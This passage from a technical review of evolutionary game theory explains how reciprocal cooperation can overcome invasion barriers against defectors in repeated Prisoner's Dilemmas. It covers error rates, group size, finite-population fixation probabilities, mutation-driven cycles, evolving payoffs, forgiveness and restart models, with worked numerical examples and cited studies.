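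Unconditional cooperators make the population vulnerable to defectors again after the original defectors have gone. They and the reciprocators then behave identically and earn the same, so selection no longer keeps their proportions stable. Sigmund and Brandt note in *Der Gute, der Böse und der Diskriminator* that defectors cannot invade a population of discriminating cooperators, but unconditional altruists can. In the example, if unconditional cooperators spread until fewer than 37% of the population reciprocate, a rare defector earns more than anyone else.

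The outcome depends on how far the reciprocators have declined when a few defectors appear. If reciprocators are down to 20%, the defectors grow to about 30% of the population, mostly at the expense of the unconditional cooperators, until too few of those are left to exploit. The defectors then die out, leaving reciprocators at about 69%. If reciprocators had started below 5.6%, the defectors would have taken over permanently.

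### What a single mistake does

Reciprocators and unconditional cooperators tie only when nobody makes mistakes. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. In the next round, its partner copies the defection, while the first player copies the partner's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting. In *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017) calculate that in an endlessly repeated donation game, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves. Its average payoff therefore drops from b − c to half that, however rare mistakes are.

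The halving takes many rounds, so rare mistakes do little harm in a short game. If pairs play ten rounds on average and each move goes wrong one time in a hundred, two tit-for-tat players still cooperate in about 91% of their moves. But two unconditional cooperators manage 99%, which breaks the tie between the strategies and lets unconditional cooperators invade the reciprocators by selection instead of by chance.

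Mistakes also put a floor under the invasion barrier. In an endless game without them, losing the first round costs nothing in the long run, and any share of reciprocators above zero is enough. With an error rate e, the resting points that Baek and colleagues find imply a barrier against ALLD of

x* = 2ec / [(b − c)(1 − 2e)]

which is about 1% when b = 3, c = 1 and e = 0.01. Above it the population doesn't settle on tit-for-tat. Reciprocators displace defectors, unconditional cooperators displace reciprocators, and defectors return to exploit the unconditional cooperators. For these values the population circles around a point where each type has about a third.

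Mutation draws the population to that point, and a high enough mutation rate removes the defecting equilibrium. By Baek and colleagues' approximate formula, this happens here when more than about 0.24% of offspring switch strategy. Steady mutation can therefore carry even a population of defectors over a 1% barrier.

Baek and colleagues also solved the equations numerically with b = 1. Every starting population they tried led to the mixed outcome when c was 0.8, but some led to near-total defection when c was 0.9. Every type made up at least a tenth of each starting population, so none resembled a population with 1% reciprocators. Strategies that recover from mistakes avoid much of this trouble. One example is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

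### Raising investment by small steps

In all these models the first reciprocator risks the full cost of cooperating. In 2002 the biologists Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli studied a continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, in which agents choose how much to invest in their partner in each round. An agent bases its choice on its own last payoff, investing more when the partnership has been profitable. In the simplest rule of this kind it invests

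α + β × (last payoff)

where α is what it invests unprompted and β is its responsiveness. Offspring inherit these tendencies with small mutations. Killingback and Doebeli showed, mathematically and in simulations, that investment could climb gradually from a non-cooperative start and that cooperation then persisted.

A version with proportional costs and benefits shows how this can happen. Let each unit invested cost c and give the partner b. If an agent permanently invests one unit more, its partner profits and invests more in return. Once the two have adjusted to each other, the partner's investment has risen by

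s = βb / (1 + βc)

and the extra unit has paid for itself if sb > c. This is Hamilton's rule with the partner's response in the place of relatedness. For b = 3 and c = 1, a responsiveness of 0.2 makes s equal to 0.5, so an extra unit costs 1 and brings back 1.5. If responsiveness is only 0.1, it brings back about 0.8, and selection pushes investment down. The dividing line is β = 1/8.

The slightly more generous mutant faces no invasion barrier because the ordinary members of the population reward it, so it doesn't have to find another mutant. The result therefore depends on those members already being responsive. They start out non-cooperative because α is close to zero, but they differ from ALLD players, who have a β of zero and would never return anything. Selection cannot raise β where nobody invests, since payoffs are zero and responding to them makes no difference. Responsiveness must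 therefore drift upwards or have evolved for some other purpose.

The game must also last long enough for the partner's response to make up for the investment. With proportional costs and benefits, a large increase in α is advantageous whenever a small one is, so the steps need not be small. Small steps become important when returns diminish, because a large increase could overshoot the level at which investing is still advantageous.

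Results like this also depend on which strategies a model includes. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) added ambiguous reciprocity, a class of strategies that most models of reciprocal altruism ignore, and found that it undermined cooperation under repeated interaction. Gradual escalation may still be a route out of defection, but a model that leaves out these strategies will make it look more reliable than it is.

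### Larger groups

A reciprocator that stops cooperating harms only the defector when they interact as a pair, but in a larger group it also harms the other cooperators. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1988 that this badly hurts reciprocity's chances of getting started. Boyd and colleagues describe the group version of tit-for-tat as a strategy that cooperates in the first round and continues to cooperate if at least a set number of members did so in the previous round.

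Suppose that each cooperator in a group of n pays c to give the others a total of b, and that reciprocators continue only if everyone cooperated. In a randomly formed group, a reciprocator finds that all n − 1 companions are reciprocators with probability x^(n−1). It loses c in the first round compared with a defector. If the whole group reciprocates, it gains b − c in each of the T − 1 later rounds, where T is the average length of the game. The barrier is therefore

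x* = {c / [(T − 1)(b − c)]}^(1/(n−1))

For b = 3 and c = 1 this gives the following values.

| Group size | Barrier, 10 rounds | Barrier, 100 rounds | Rounds needed from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.5% | 51 |
| 4 | 38% | 17% | 500,000 |
| 10 | 73% | 56% | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 40 | 93% | 87% | 5 × 10⁷⁷ |

Longer games, which lower the barrier so effectively for pairs, barely help a group of forty.

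Less demanding reciprocators do better, especially when some assortment brings them together. Boyd and colleagues model foragers who live in bands drawn at random from larger ethnolinguistic groups. People seldom migrate between these larger groups, so members of each are slightly related. The benefit a cooperator produces goes to everyone in its band, including itself. By the model's formulas, with bands of ten, relatedness of 0.05 and a benefit four times the cost, rare cooperators who continue cooperating whenever at least two others do can spread if interactions last 14 rounds on average, but they need more than 6,000 rounds if they require at least seven others to cooperate.

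The gap arises because a rare cooperator has about a 9.5% chance of sharing its band with two or more others, but only about one chance in 33,000 of sharing it with seven or more. Earlier models treated each companion's relatedness as independent, which put the chance of seven or more at about one in 39 million. In a real population, if one companion has the gene, the others are more likely to have it too, because they belong to the same partly related group.

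Boyd and colleagues remain cautious about reciprocity in human groups. In their model, tolerant reciprocators spread only if relatedness among foragers is at the high end of published estimates, and even then they end up as a minority alongside defectors. The model also lets successful groups grow, so it leaves out most of the competition between relatives that can cancel the benefit of helping them. They think punishing non-cooperators explains widespread cooperation better than withdrawing cooperation does.

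Another reply to Boyd and Richerson concerns their assumption that reciprocators either cooperate fully or not at all. Takezawa, in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, calls their conclusion premature, because the outcome changes significantly when members continuously adjust their contributions to the average of the others'. Suppose that each member contributes 0.9 of what the others gave on average, and one member permanently gives a unit more. In the long run, each of the others raises its contribution by 0.9 in a pair, 0.5 in a group of ten and 0.19 in a group of forty. With b = 3 and c = 1, the member who gives the extra unit loses 1 and gets back 2.7, 1.5 and 0.56 respectively. It therefore gains in a group of ten, where strict reciprocators did so badly, but not in a group of forty.

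Group size also affects cooperation in laboratory experiments. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of players in repeated games while keeping fixed the payoffs from everyone cooperating, everyone defecting and one player deviating. Cooperation fell as groups grew, even though the minimum weight players had to place on future payoffs for cooperation to be an equilibrium stayed the same. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. A member of a larger group needs more people to cooperate at once, and the same difficulty raises the invasion barrier for rare reciprocators.

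## Can chance carry rare cooperators past the barrier?

The invasion barrier is absolute only in an infinite population. In a population of 100 whose pairs play ten rounds on average, tit-for-tat players earn more than defectors once there are eight of them. A lone mutant earns less than the defectors around it, but by chance it may still leave a few offspring, and so may they. If the lineage reaches eight, selection favours it. How often that happens depends on population size and on how strongly payoffs affect reproduction.

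### One birth and one death at a time

Game theorists usually model this kind of luck with the Moran process, borrowed from population genetics. When i of the N agents cooperate, a cooperator has fitness f_i and a defector has fitness g_i. Fitness is 1 − w + w × (average payoff), where w is the intensity of selection. At w = 0 the game has no effect on reproduction, and at w = 1 fitness equals payoff. At each step one agent reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces an agent drawn at random.

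The number of cooperators rises by one if a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, and falls by one in the opposite case. Both changes involve one agent of each type, so the numbers of each type cancel, and a step down is g_i/f_i times as likely as a step up. Let φ_i be the chance that i cooperators eventually take over. Then

φ_{i+1} − φ_i = (g_i/f_i)(φ_i − φ_{i−1})

Since φ_0 is 0 and φ_N is 1, these differences add up to 1. Solving for φ_1 gives the fixation probability ρ, the chance that the descendants of one mutant take over:

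ρ = 1 / [1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} Π_{i=1}^{k} (g_i/f_i)]

If the two types are equally fit, every ratio is 1 and ρ is 1/N. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) use this neutral value as a benchmark in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, so selection favours tit-for-tat replacing ALLD when ρ exceeds 1/N. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ = 0.9 and w = 1, the formula gives the following.

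| Population size | ρ for one tit-for-tat player | 1/N | ρ relative to 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.01 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.001 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | practically 0 |

Tit-for-tat does best in populations of intermediate size. In a group of three, the reciprocator has only two competitors, and the points a defector gains from it go to one of them. In a population of 10,000, the reciprocator's lineage has to grow to almost 600 agents while selection works against it at every step. Nowak and colleagues point out that ρ goes to zero as N goes to infinity, for any fixed payoffs with a barrier and any fixed w, so the replicator equation is accurate for very large populations.

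At N = 100, a lone reciprocator earns 9 while the defectors average 10.04, so selection opposes reciprocators when they are rare. It still favours their eventual takeover, because their later advantage outweighs the early handicap. Nowak and colleagues propose that a strategy should count as evolutionarily stable in a finite population only if selection opposes both invasion and replacement by another strategy. By that standard ALLD is not stable here, although it passes Maynard Smith and Price's test.

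Raising the reward for mutual cooperation helps only up to a point. Even if two reciprocators earned an unlimited amount together, and defectors earned nothing from them, a lone reciprocator in a large population would take over with probability 9/19, or 47%. It has to reproduce once before it can benefit from meeting another reciprocator, and until then it earns 9 while defectors earn 10.

### The one-third law

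For weak selection the formula reduces to a simple rule. When w is very small, ρ exceeds 1/N if the cooperators' payoff advantage, summed over every i with weight N − i, is positive. The early stages of an invasion get the most weight because every lineage has to pass through them. In a large population the weighted average of i/N is one third. The payoff advantage is a straight-line function of i/N, so its weighted average is simply its value when a third of the population cooperates. The condition is therefore

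π_CC + 2π_CD > π_DC + 2π_DD

which is the same as x* < 1/3. This is the one-third law of Nowak and colleagues. Traulsen and Hauert explain it by noting that during an invasion the invader meets its own type about a third of the time. They add that the same rule holds for many other ways of updating the population, including one in which agents compare payoffs in pairs and imitate.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an average of n rounds, the condition becomes 3n + 2(n − 1) > (n + 4) + 2n, which simplifies to n > 3, or δ above two thirds. A single reciprocator is then more likely to take over the population than a neutral mutant. Small populations need longer games, averaging more than 6.75 rounds with four members and more than 10.5 with three.

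When the barrier lies between one third and one half, a mutant of either type is less likely than a neutral one to take over a population of the other. But Traulsen and Hauert show that tit-for-tat takes over more often than ALLD does, so if mutations in both directions are equally common, the population spends more time reciprocating than defecting. This happens at 2.75 rounds, for example, where the barrier is 40%.

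The law applies only when Nw is much smaller than 1. When Nw is large, the barrier again stops almost every rare mutant. A mutant's chance of taking over can also exceed 1/N and still be small. At N = 100, δ = 0.9 and w = 0.001, a reciprocator takes over with probability 0.012, so 98.8% of such mutants fail. If one birth in a million produces a reciprocator, the population waits about 820,000 generations for one that succeeds, compared with a million for a neutral mutation. Under full-strength selection (w = 1), the wait is about 240,000 generations at N = 100 but more than 10¹⁷ at N = 10,000.

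### Routes through a third strategy

So far only two strategies have been available. With more, a population can leave defection without any reciprocator having to spread against selection to reach the barrier. Suspicious tit-for-tat, for example, defects in the first round and copies its partner afterwards. Among defectors it always defects and earns exactly what they earn, so its numbers drift. When it meets tit-for-tat, the two players take turns exploiting each other. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat earns about 23.7 from this, far more than the 10 that defectors earn from one another. Once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up 7% of the population, tit-for-tat no longer faces a barrier.

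A neutral mutant's lineage has a 1/m probability of reaching m members before dying out. In a population of 10,000, the suspicious type therefore reaches 7% about once in 680 attempts, whereas a lone tit-for-tat player facing only ALLD had less than one chance in 10¹⁵. A tit-for-tat mutant still has to appear while the suspicious type is common, and that may take a long time if mutations are rare.

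Theorists call this an indirect invasion. One mutant spreads by drift because it does no worse than the residents, and its presence lets in a second mutant that the residents alone would have kept out. Cooperation is vulnerable to the same process, because unconditional cooperators (ALLC) can drift in among reciprocators and let defectors back in. According to *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, earlier work established that no strategy in the repeated dilemma can resist every indirect invasion when the available strategies are unrestricted. If so, neither defection nor any form of reciprocity is permanent, and the useful quantity is how long a population stays in each.

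### Cycles in a finite population

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, modelled ALLD, tit-for-tat and ALLC in finite populations with recurrent mutation. In their model, tit-for-tat has a slightly reduced payoff because it is more complicated, and every strategy mutates into each of the other two at the same rate. ALLD is then the only strategy that is strictly the best reply to itself. The population nevertheless cycled from ALLD to tit-for-tat to ALLC and back to ALLD, and its average composition over time could be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat.

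The fixation probabilities show how a population can spend most of its time on tit-for-tat even though it is so easy to invade. Suppose again that N = 100, δ = 0.9 and w = 1, but with no complexity cost and with mutations so rare that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one arrives. Tit-for-tat replaces ALLD with probability 0.042, ALLC replaces tit-for-tat by drift with probability 0.01, and ALLD replaces ALLC with probability 0.41. The population leaves ALLC quickly, ALLD slowly and tit-for-tat more slowly still, so it spends about 80% of its time on tit-for-tat, 19% on ALLD and 2% on ALLC. With N = 1,000 instead, ALLD's share rises to 57%, because reciprocators have much more trouble getting past the barrier.

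*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that one tit-for-tat player in a population of 100 takes over from ALLD with probability 0.013, only slightly above the neutral 0.01, even though defectors cannot exploit tit-for-tat in that model. After tit-for-tat has taken over, mistakes speed up its loss. They start cycles of retaliation between tit-for-tat players, and ALLC invades easily because it avoids them.

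This result depends heavily on the assumption that every mutation is equally likely. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced uniform mutation in the model with these three strategies with other reasonable patterns and found less cooperation. In the example above, suppose that defectors could mutate only into unconditional cooperators. Each such mutant would die without offspring among defectors, and the population would stay at ALLD permanently. A mutation from unconditional defection to conditional cooperation may be a large step for a real organism, so this is a serious objection to any claim that luck gets reciprocity started.

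More frequent mutation can protect cooperation once it exists. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports simulations of at least a billion steps with unconditional defectors, unconditional cooperators and generous tit-for-tat players, who reciprocate but sometimes forgive a defection. When mutations are very rare, the population drifts from generous tit-for-tat towards unconditional cooperation, and defectors then take over. At higher rates, mutation keeps supplying a few defectors. Reciprocators do strictly better against them than unconditional cooperators do, so the drift stops. If every offspring picks its strategy at random, selection has no effect, each strategy makes up about a third of the population and the cooperation rate is 57%.

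### Cycles without luck

Recurrent mutation can move even an infinite population away from defection, as it did in Baek and colleagues' model with mistakes. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014) added mutation to the replicator equation for ALLD, tit-for-tat and ALLC. Pairs play endlessly for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a small amount is deducted from tit-for-tat's payoff each round. ALLD eventually takes over without mutation, but with mutation the population can settle into a limit cycle, an endlessly repeating loop that nearby populations approach.

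In one example, 8% of the offspring of unconditional defectors (ALLD) become unconditional cooperators (ALLC), no other mutation occurs, and playing tit-for-tat lowers a player's payoff by 0.04 per round. The population circles around a mix of 8% ALLD, 41% tit-for-tat and 51% ALLC. Defectors are nearly absent for most of each cycle and return in brief spikes.

But a population of defectors would not reach this cycle, because the same equations have another stable state, with 90% ALLD and 10% ALLC, and a population that starts near it stays there. Toupo and colleagues found a cycle for each of the six possible one-way mutations, even at arbitrarily small mutation rates and costs, and they suggest that the usual picture, in which defection wins, is therefore too pessimistic. For a population that starts out defecting, the outcome depends on whether the defecting state is also stable.

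When every strategy can mutate into every other, there is sometimes no defecting state, and the cycle then attracts every starting population. The equations imply that if each mutation happens once in a thousand births, a defecting state exists only when playing tit-for-tat lowers a player's payoff by more than about 0.09 per round. If the reduction is smaller, mutation keeps enough tit-for-tat players in the population for them to benefit from one another, and their numbers grow. This is easier in the model than it would be in practice, because the model's game never ends and tit-for-tat therefore loses nothing by cooperating in the first round.

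### Noise and the depth of a basin

Payoffs can also vary by chance. In 1990 Dean Foster and Peyton Young added random shocks to the replicator equation, so that each type's growth rate fluctuates around the rate its average payoff would give it. Because the shocks are proportional to the type's share of the population, they can enlarge a small minority of cooperators but cannot introduce cooperators into a population that has none.

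One can picture such a population as a ball on a landscape that slopes downhill in the direction selection pushes. When there is a barrier, the landscape has a valley at full defection, another at full cooperation and a ridge at x*. A population escapes from defection if a run of shocks carries it over the ridge, which is harder the deeper the valley. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares the two depths for grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and never cooperates again. Against ALLD it earns the same as tit-for-tat. Integrating the replicator equation gives

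depth of cooperation / depth of defection = (1 − x*)³(1 + x*) / [x*³(2 − x*)]

This ratio is 1 when x* is one half. It is about 2,200 at δ = 0.9, where x* is 1/17, so a cooperative population is far harder to dislodge than a defecting one.

Schaefer proposes that cooperation emerges once the ratio of depths exceeds δ/(1 − δ), apart from a correction for how often players experiment. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this happens at a δ of about 0.615. Cooperation becomes risk dominant at 0.6 and satisfies the one-third law at 0.667. Because the ratio depends only on x*, Schaefer's rule differs from risk dominance only in requiring a lower barrier when δ is higher.

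Schaefer fitted the rule to pairs of Q-learners, simple programs that learn by trial and error, and compared it with data from laboratory experiments on people under 24 sets of conditions. The cooperation rates of people and programs had a correlation above 0.8. His rule and risk dominance make different predictions in only one of the laboratory cases, where fewer than half of the subjects cooperated, as his rule predicts. He describes the approach as exploratory and doesn't derive the link between the equation and learning. People in these experiments choose their own first moves, so the data can't show what would happen to a population with 1% cooperators.

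### When the payoffs evolve too

All these models hold b and c fixed while strategies change. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let both strategies and payoffs mutate and pass to offspring. Populations of 100 agents played an endlessly repeated donation game, using any strategy that depends only on the previous round. Cooperative strategies came to dominate while payoffs were fixed at b = 3 and c = 1, but defectors replaced them once payoffs began to evolve.

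The collapse depends on a trade-off in which a larger benefit comes at a larger cost:

b = γc + k

Stewart and Plotkin set γ to 1.25, which makes k 1.75. Cooperators who deal mainly with other cooperators earn b − c, or 0.25c + 1.75, so selection favours mutations that raise c. But the ratio b/c is 1.25 + 1.75/c, which falls as c rises. When c rises from 1 to 7, b reaches 10.5 and the payoff from mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 3.5, but b/c falls from 3 to 1.5.

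That ratio determines which strategies can stay established in a population. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if selection favours no mutant against it. Under the exact conditions they derive, when b/c is 3, 71% of the strategies that cooperate with themselves are robust, compared with 13% of those that defect against themselves. When b/c is 1.5, the figures are 21% and 30%. Each mutation that raises the reward for mutual cooperation therefore makes cooperation slightly easier to displace, and average fitness often ends up lower than at the start.

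The result held under weaker selection, smaller mutations to strategies and rarer mutations to payoffs, but it depends on the trade-off between b and c. If b can rise while c stays the same, cooperation remains stable. If γ is below 1 and the mutation affects only its bearer's payoffs, costs rise faster than benefits, selection pushes both down, and cooperation becomes more common although its payoff falls. Stewart and Plotkin argue that their version of the trade-off occurs in nature, as in marine bacteria that release molecules to collect iron. A mutation that improves a cell's uptake of these molecules gives it more of the shared benefit at a higher metabolic cost, and defectors are often common in such populations.

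Their simulations start from established cooperation, so they concern how long it lasts, not how it begins. Once cooperation has disappeared, b and c no longer affect anyone's payoff, so selection cannot restore the ratio between them that cooperation needs. In further simulations, cooperators could evolve to recover part of the benefit they lost to defectors. Cooperation collapsed as before, but the few remaining cooperators then evolved to recover more and more of this benefit, until the game became a snowdrift game. The populations ended up dominated by strategies that alternate between cooperating and defecting.

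## Which cooperative strategies are reached from the most starting points?

Tit-for-tat is one of many strategies that cooperate with their own kind in a repeated game. Others never forgive a defection, forgive after a fixed number of rounds, or open with defection and cooperate only later. When many strategies compete, a population may settle on any of several cooperative ones, and it reaches some of them from far more starting points than others. The strategies that are hardest to displace once common are often poor at displacing defectors when they start out rare.

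### Resisting any mixture of invaders

Dal Bó and Pujals (2020), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, ask which strategies keep a sizeable basin whatever they compete with. They define a strategy as having a uniformly large basin if the replicator dynamics return the population to that strategy whenever all other strategies together make up no more than a fixed share K of the population. The same K must work against every finite set of invaders, in all games that are long enough and have few enough mistakes.

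Dal Bó and Pujals prove that it is enough to test invading strategies in pairs. Testing them one at a time can miss two strategies that do badly alone but well against each other. Larger mixtures don't need separate tests because, under the replicator equation, the growth of the invaders' combined share depends only on what strategies earn in pairwise encounters.

The definition includes mistakes because they break ties in payoff between strategies. Without mistakes, a mutant that differs from the residents only in situations that never arise earns the same as they do. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed in 1987 that, because of such ties, no strategy in the repeated dilemma is evolutionarily stable. If every move has a small chance of going wrong, every situation sometimes arises, so differences in behaviour can affect payoffs.

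The share of starting populations that end up at always defect (ALLD) has no fixed minimum as games get longer and mistakes rarer. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an average of n rounds, grim trigger does better than ALLD once it makes up more than 1/(2n − 3) of a population of defectors, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat. Even a very small minority of grim players can therefore overturn defection if the game is long enough and mistakes are rare enough.

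### The cost of never forgiving

Grim trigger has no uniformly large basin either. Two grim players cooperate until one defects by mistake, and then both defect for the rest of the game, as two ALLD players would.

A mutant could play grim trigger, except that after a particular mistake it cooperates once more and keeps cooperating as long as its partner does. Two such mutants return to earning 3 per round, while two grim players earn 1. A mutant that meets a grim player loses 1 in one round and then goes back to defecting. Since the game is equally likely to continue after every round, n rounds still remain on average after the mistake. The mutant's barrier is therefore again 1/(2n − 3), or about 0.5% when games average 100 rounds.

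Grim trigger is no safer when mistakes are rare. The mutant gains or loses only in games where the mistake has happened, so the probability of the mistake cancels out of the barrier and affects only how fast the mutant spreads.

Dal Bó and Pujals extend this argument to every unforgiving strategy, meaning one that defects forever after at least one possible history of play. They describe the mutant's cooperative move as a secret handshake like Robson's, except that the mutant is exploited for one round.

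They also prove a stronger result for symmetric strategies, which react to what happened without regard to who did it. A symmetric strategy with a uniformly large basin must return to nearly full cooperation after every history. Suppose the residents earn less than R after some history. A mutant can then use the handshake to earn R with its own kind. To keep out a small group of mutants, the residents must respond to a failed handshake in a way that lowers the mutant's payoff. But the mutant behaves like a resident after the handshake fails, and a symmetric strategy treats both players alike, so the residents' payoff falls as much as the mutant's. There must therefore be another history after which the residents earn even less, and the same argument applies there. Each repetition lowers their payoff by at least a fixed amount, so it would eventually fall below the worst payoff in the game,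 which is impossible.

Tit-for-tat is not symmetric, because after a one-sided defection the victim retaliates while the offender cooperates. A more forgiving strategy can still invade it from any starting share. Retaliating after a partner's mistake earns an average of 2.5 per round, while letting the mistake pass earns 3, so in a long game the forgiving strategy earns more against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat does.

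### How long to punish

Forgiving too easily is also a mistake. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who exploits a cooperator earns 2 more than it would from mutual cooperation. To make exploitation unprofitable, the cooperator has to reduce the exploiter's later payoffs by more than 2 in total. Compared with mutual cooperation, the exploiter loses 2 in each round of mutual defection and 3 in each round in which it cooperates while the other player defects. Dal Bó and Pujals show that a strategy has a uniformly large basin if it punishes enough in this sense, restores cooperation when it plays against itself, and ensures that any departure from its rule lowers the payoff of the player who departs.

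Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection with one round of mutual defection and then cooperates again. It has a uniformly large basin if 2R > T + P, but with the usual payoffs both sides equal 6. A player who exploits it gains 2 by defecting and then loses 2 in the punishment round. Because the game may end before the punishment, exploiting it is slightly profitable on average. ALLD also earns more against itself than win-stay, lose-shift earns against ALLD, so ALLD takes over from any starting mix of the two.

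If R is 4 instead of 3, a player who exploits win-stay, lose-shift gains 1 in one round and loses 3 in the next, and the strategy has a uniformly large basin of attraction. It would still have trouble getting started. Against ALLD it cooperates every other round, so it averages 0.5 per round, while ALLD earns 1 against itself. Against another win-stay, lose-shift player it earns 4, while ALLD averages 3. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.5, it does better than ALLD only when it makes up more than a third of a population containing the two strategies. Longer games don't lower this threshold, because the strategy keeps trying to cooperate with defectors and loses payoff each time.

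Dal Bó and Pujals also consider trigger strategies that punish any departure from the rule with k rounds of defection and then cooperate again. They prove that in every Prisoner's Dilemma such a strategy has a uniformly large basin if k is large enough. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the game is very long. Over each cycle of k + 1 rounds against a defector, a cooperator earns 1 less than another defector would. Against a cooperator, it earns 3(k + 1), which is 2k − 2 more than the 5 + k a defector would earn. The barrier against ALLD is therefore 1/(2k − 1).

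| Rounds of punishment | Barrier against ALLD, without mistakes | Rounds in which a pair tries to cooperate, with 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 96% |
| 5 | 11% | 90% |
| 10 | 5% | 82% |
| 51 | just under 1% | 36% |

If punishment lasts long enough for a 1% minority to overturn ALLD, the winners then spend most of their time punishing one another, even if only one move in a hundred goes wrong. A population might avoid this trade-off by moving in stages. Grim players could start as a small minority and displace defectors, and mutants that forgive one more kind of mistake could then displace the grim players. Each stage would face the low barrier of 1/(2n − 3).

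### Starting again after a disagreement

Punishment works poorly if a defector can leave and start again with someone new. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies cooperation that does not rely on retaliation. Each agent has a fixed sequence of m moves and repeats the last one indefinitely. Two agents play their sequences together until their moves differ. Both then collect that round's payoffs and restart their sequences.

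If everyone's sequence began with cooperation, a defector would earn 5 in the first round, restart, and earn 5 again. Opening with mutual defection reduces the payoff from restarting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, breaking off cooperation gains 2 once, and each opening round of mutual defection then earns 2 less than continued cooperation would. In a very long game, one opening defection only cancels the gain, so a stable cooperative sequence needs at least two. Russell and colleagues call this opening the hazing period. After it, any moves are possible as long as the last one is cooperation. With three moves, the only stable sequences are therefore DDD and DDC, where D stands for defection and C for cooperation. With seven moves there are 17.

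To find how many cooperators are needed to displace pure defection, we can compare the sequence that always defects with the one that defects m − 1 times and then cooperates. Both defect before round m, so they earn the same against every sequence that cooperates earlier. Their payoffs can differ only when they play each other or copies of themselves.

Suppose the partner cooperates from round m onwards. From that round, the last-step cooperator earns R every time. The pure defector earns T once, then P for m − 1 rounds while the pair repeats the opening, then T again. If each later round counts δ times as much as the one before, the cooperator's gain per cycle is

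(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δ^(m−1)) − (T − R)

If the partner is a pure defector instead, the last-step cooperator loses P once per cycle, since S is zero. Dividing the gain by the loss gives the boundary that Russell and colleagues derive:

φ = [(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δ^(m−1)) − (T − R)] / P

Last-step cooperators increase relative to pure defectors when there are fewer than φ pure defectors for each last-step cooperator. If those are the only two types, the barrier is therefore a last-step cooperator share of 1/(1 + φ).

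With three moves and δ = 0.9, φ is 2(0.9 + 0.81) − 2, or 1.42. DDC therefore displaces DDD if DDC starts with more than 41% of their combined share. Russell and colleagues prove that for these payoffs the same threshold decides the outcome when all eight three-move sequences are present, whatever the shares of the other six. As δ approaches 1, the threshold falls to one third. Below a δ of about 0.618, φ is negative and defection wins from every mixed start.

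Longer sequences lower the barrier. When δ is close to 1, the barrier for a sequence of length m is 1/(2m − 3), the tit-for-tat formula with sequence length in place of the number of rounds. A 1% minority then needs 51 opening defections, but at δ = 0.99 it needs 71. The delay lowers payoffs so much that, with later rounds discounted, two agents that open with 71 defections average 1.98 per round, compared with 2.96 for two agents that open with only two.

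Late cooperators also have an advantage over early ones. Against its own kind, DDCC starts cooperating one round sooner than DDDC does, but each averages 3 per round in a very long game. When the two meet, both defect for two rounds, DDDC exploits DDCC in the third, and they restart. DDDC averages 7/3 from this and DDCC only 2/3, so DDCC spreads against DDDC only if it makes up more than 7/9 (78%) of the two combined.

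Simulations by Russell and colleagues show the same pattern. With seven moves and 100,000 random starting populations, the sequences with long hazing periods were reached from the most starting points. The share of starting populations that reached the sequence with the highest payoff shrank as the permitted length increased.

The basin of pure defection also provably shrinks to nothing as m grows and δ approaches 1. With seven moves and δ = 0.99, pure defection can win from at most 9% of random starts. But these starts contain few pure defectors, averaging less than 1% of the population, because seven moves allow 128 sequences. A population of 99% pure defectors and 1% last-step cooperators has φ = 9.6 against it and returns to defection.

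Accidental restarts make it even harder for cooperation to get started. If a pair restarts with probability ε even when its moves agree, δ(1 − ε) replaces δ in the formula. With the usual payoffs, φ cannot exceed 2/ε − 4, however long the sequence and the game. Some cooperative sequence remains stable for any ε below one half, but a 1% minority of last-step cooperators can displace defectors only if ε is below about 1.9%.

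Every agent in this model follows the restart rule, which is not inherited. Russell and colleagues suggest letting agents learn when to restart. Until someone does that, the model explains how cooperation could spread under the rule, but not how the rule could arise.

### The barrier in laboratory experiments

Experiments with people can test whether a lower barrier makes cooperation more common. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University undergraduates play repeated games over 18 sessions. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game continued, and after each game it put the players into new pairs. Each person played between 23 and 77 games, all with the same payoffs and the same chance of continuing after each round.

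Dal Bó and Fréchette ran an experiment with six treatments. In all six, T was 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48 and δ was one half or three quarters. They measured the basin of always defecting against grim trigger, which is the barrier x*. Here, x* is the probability of meeting a cooperative partner above which cooperating earns more than defecting.

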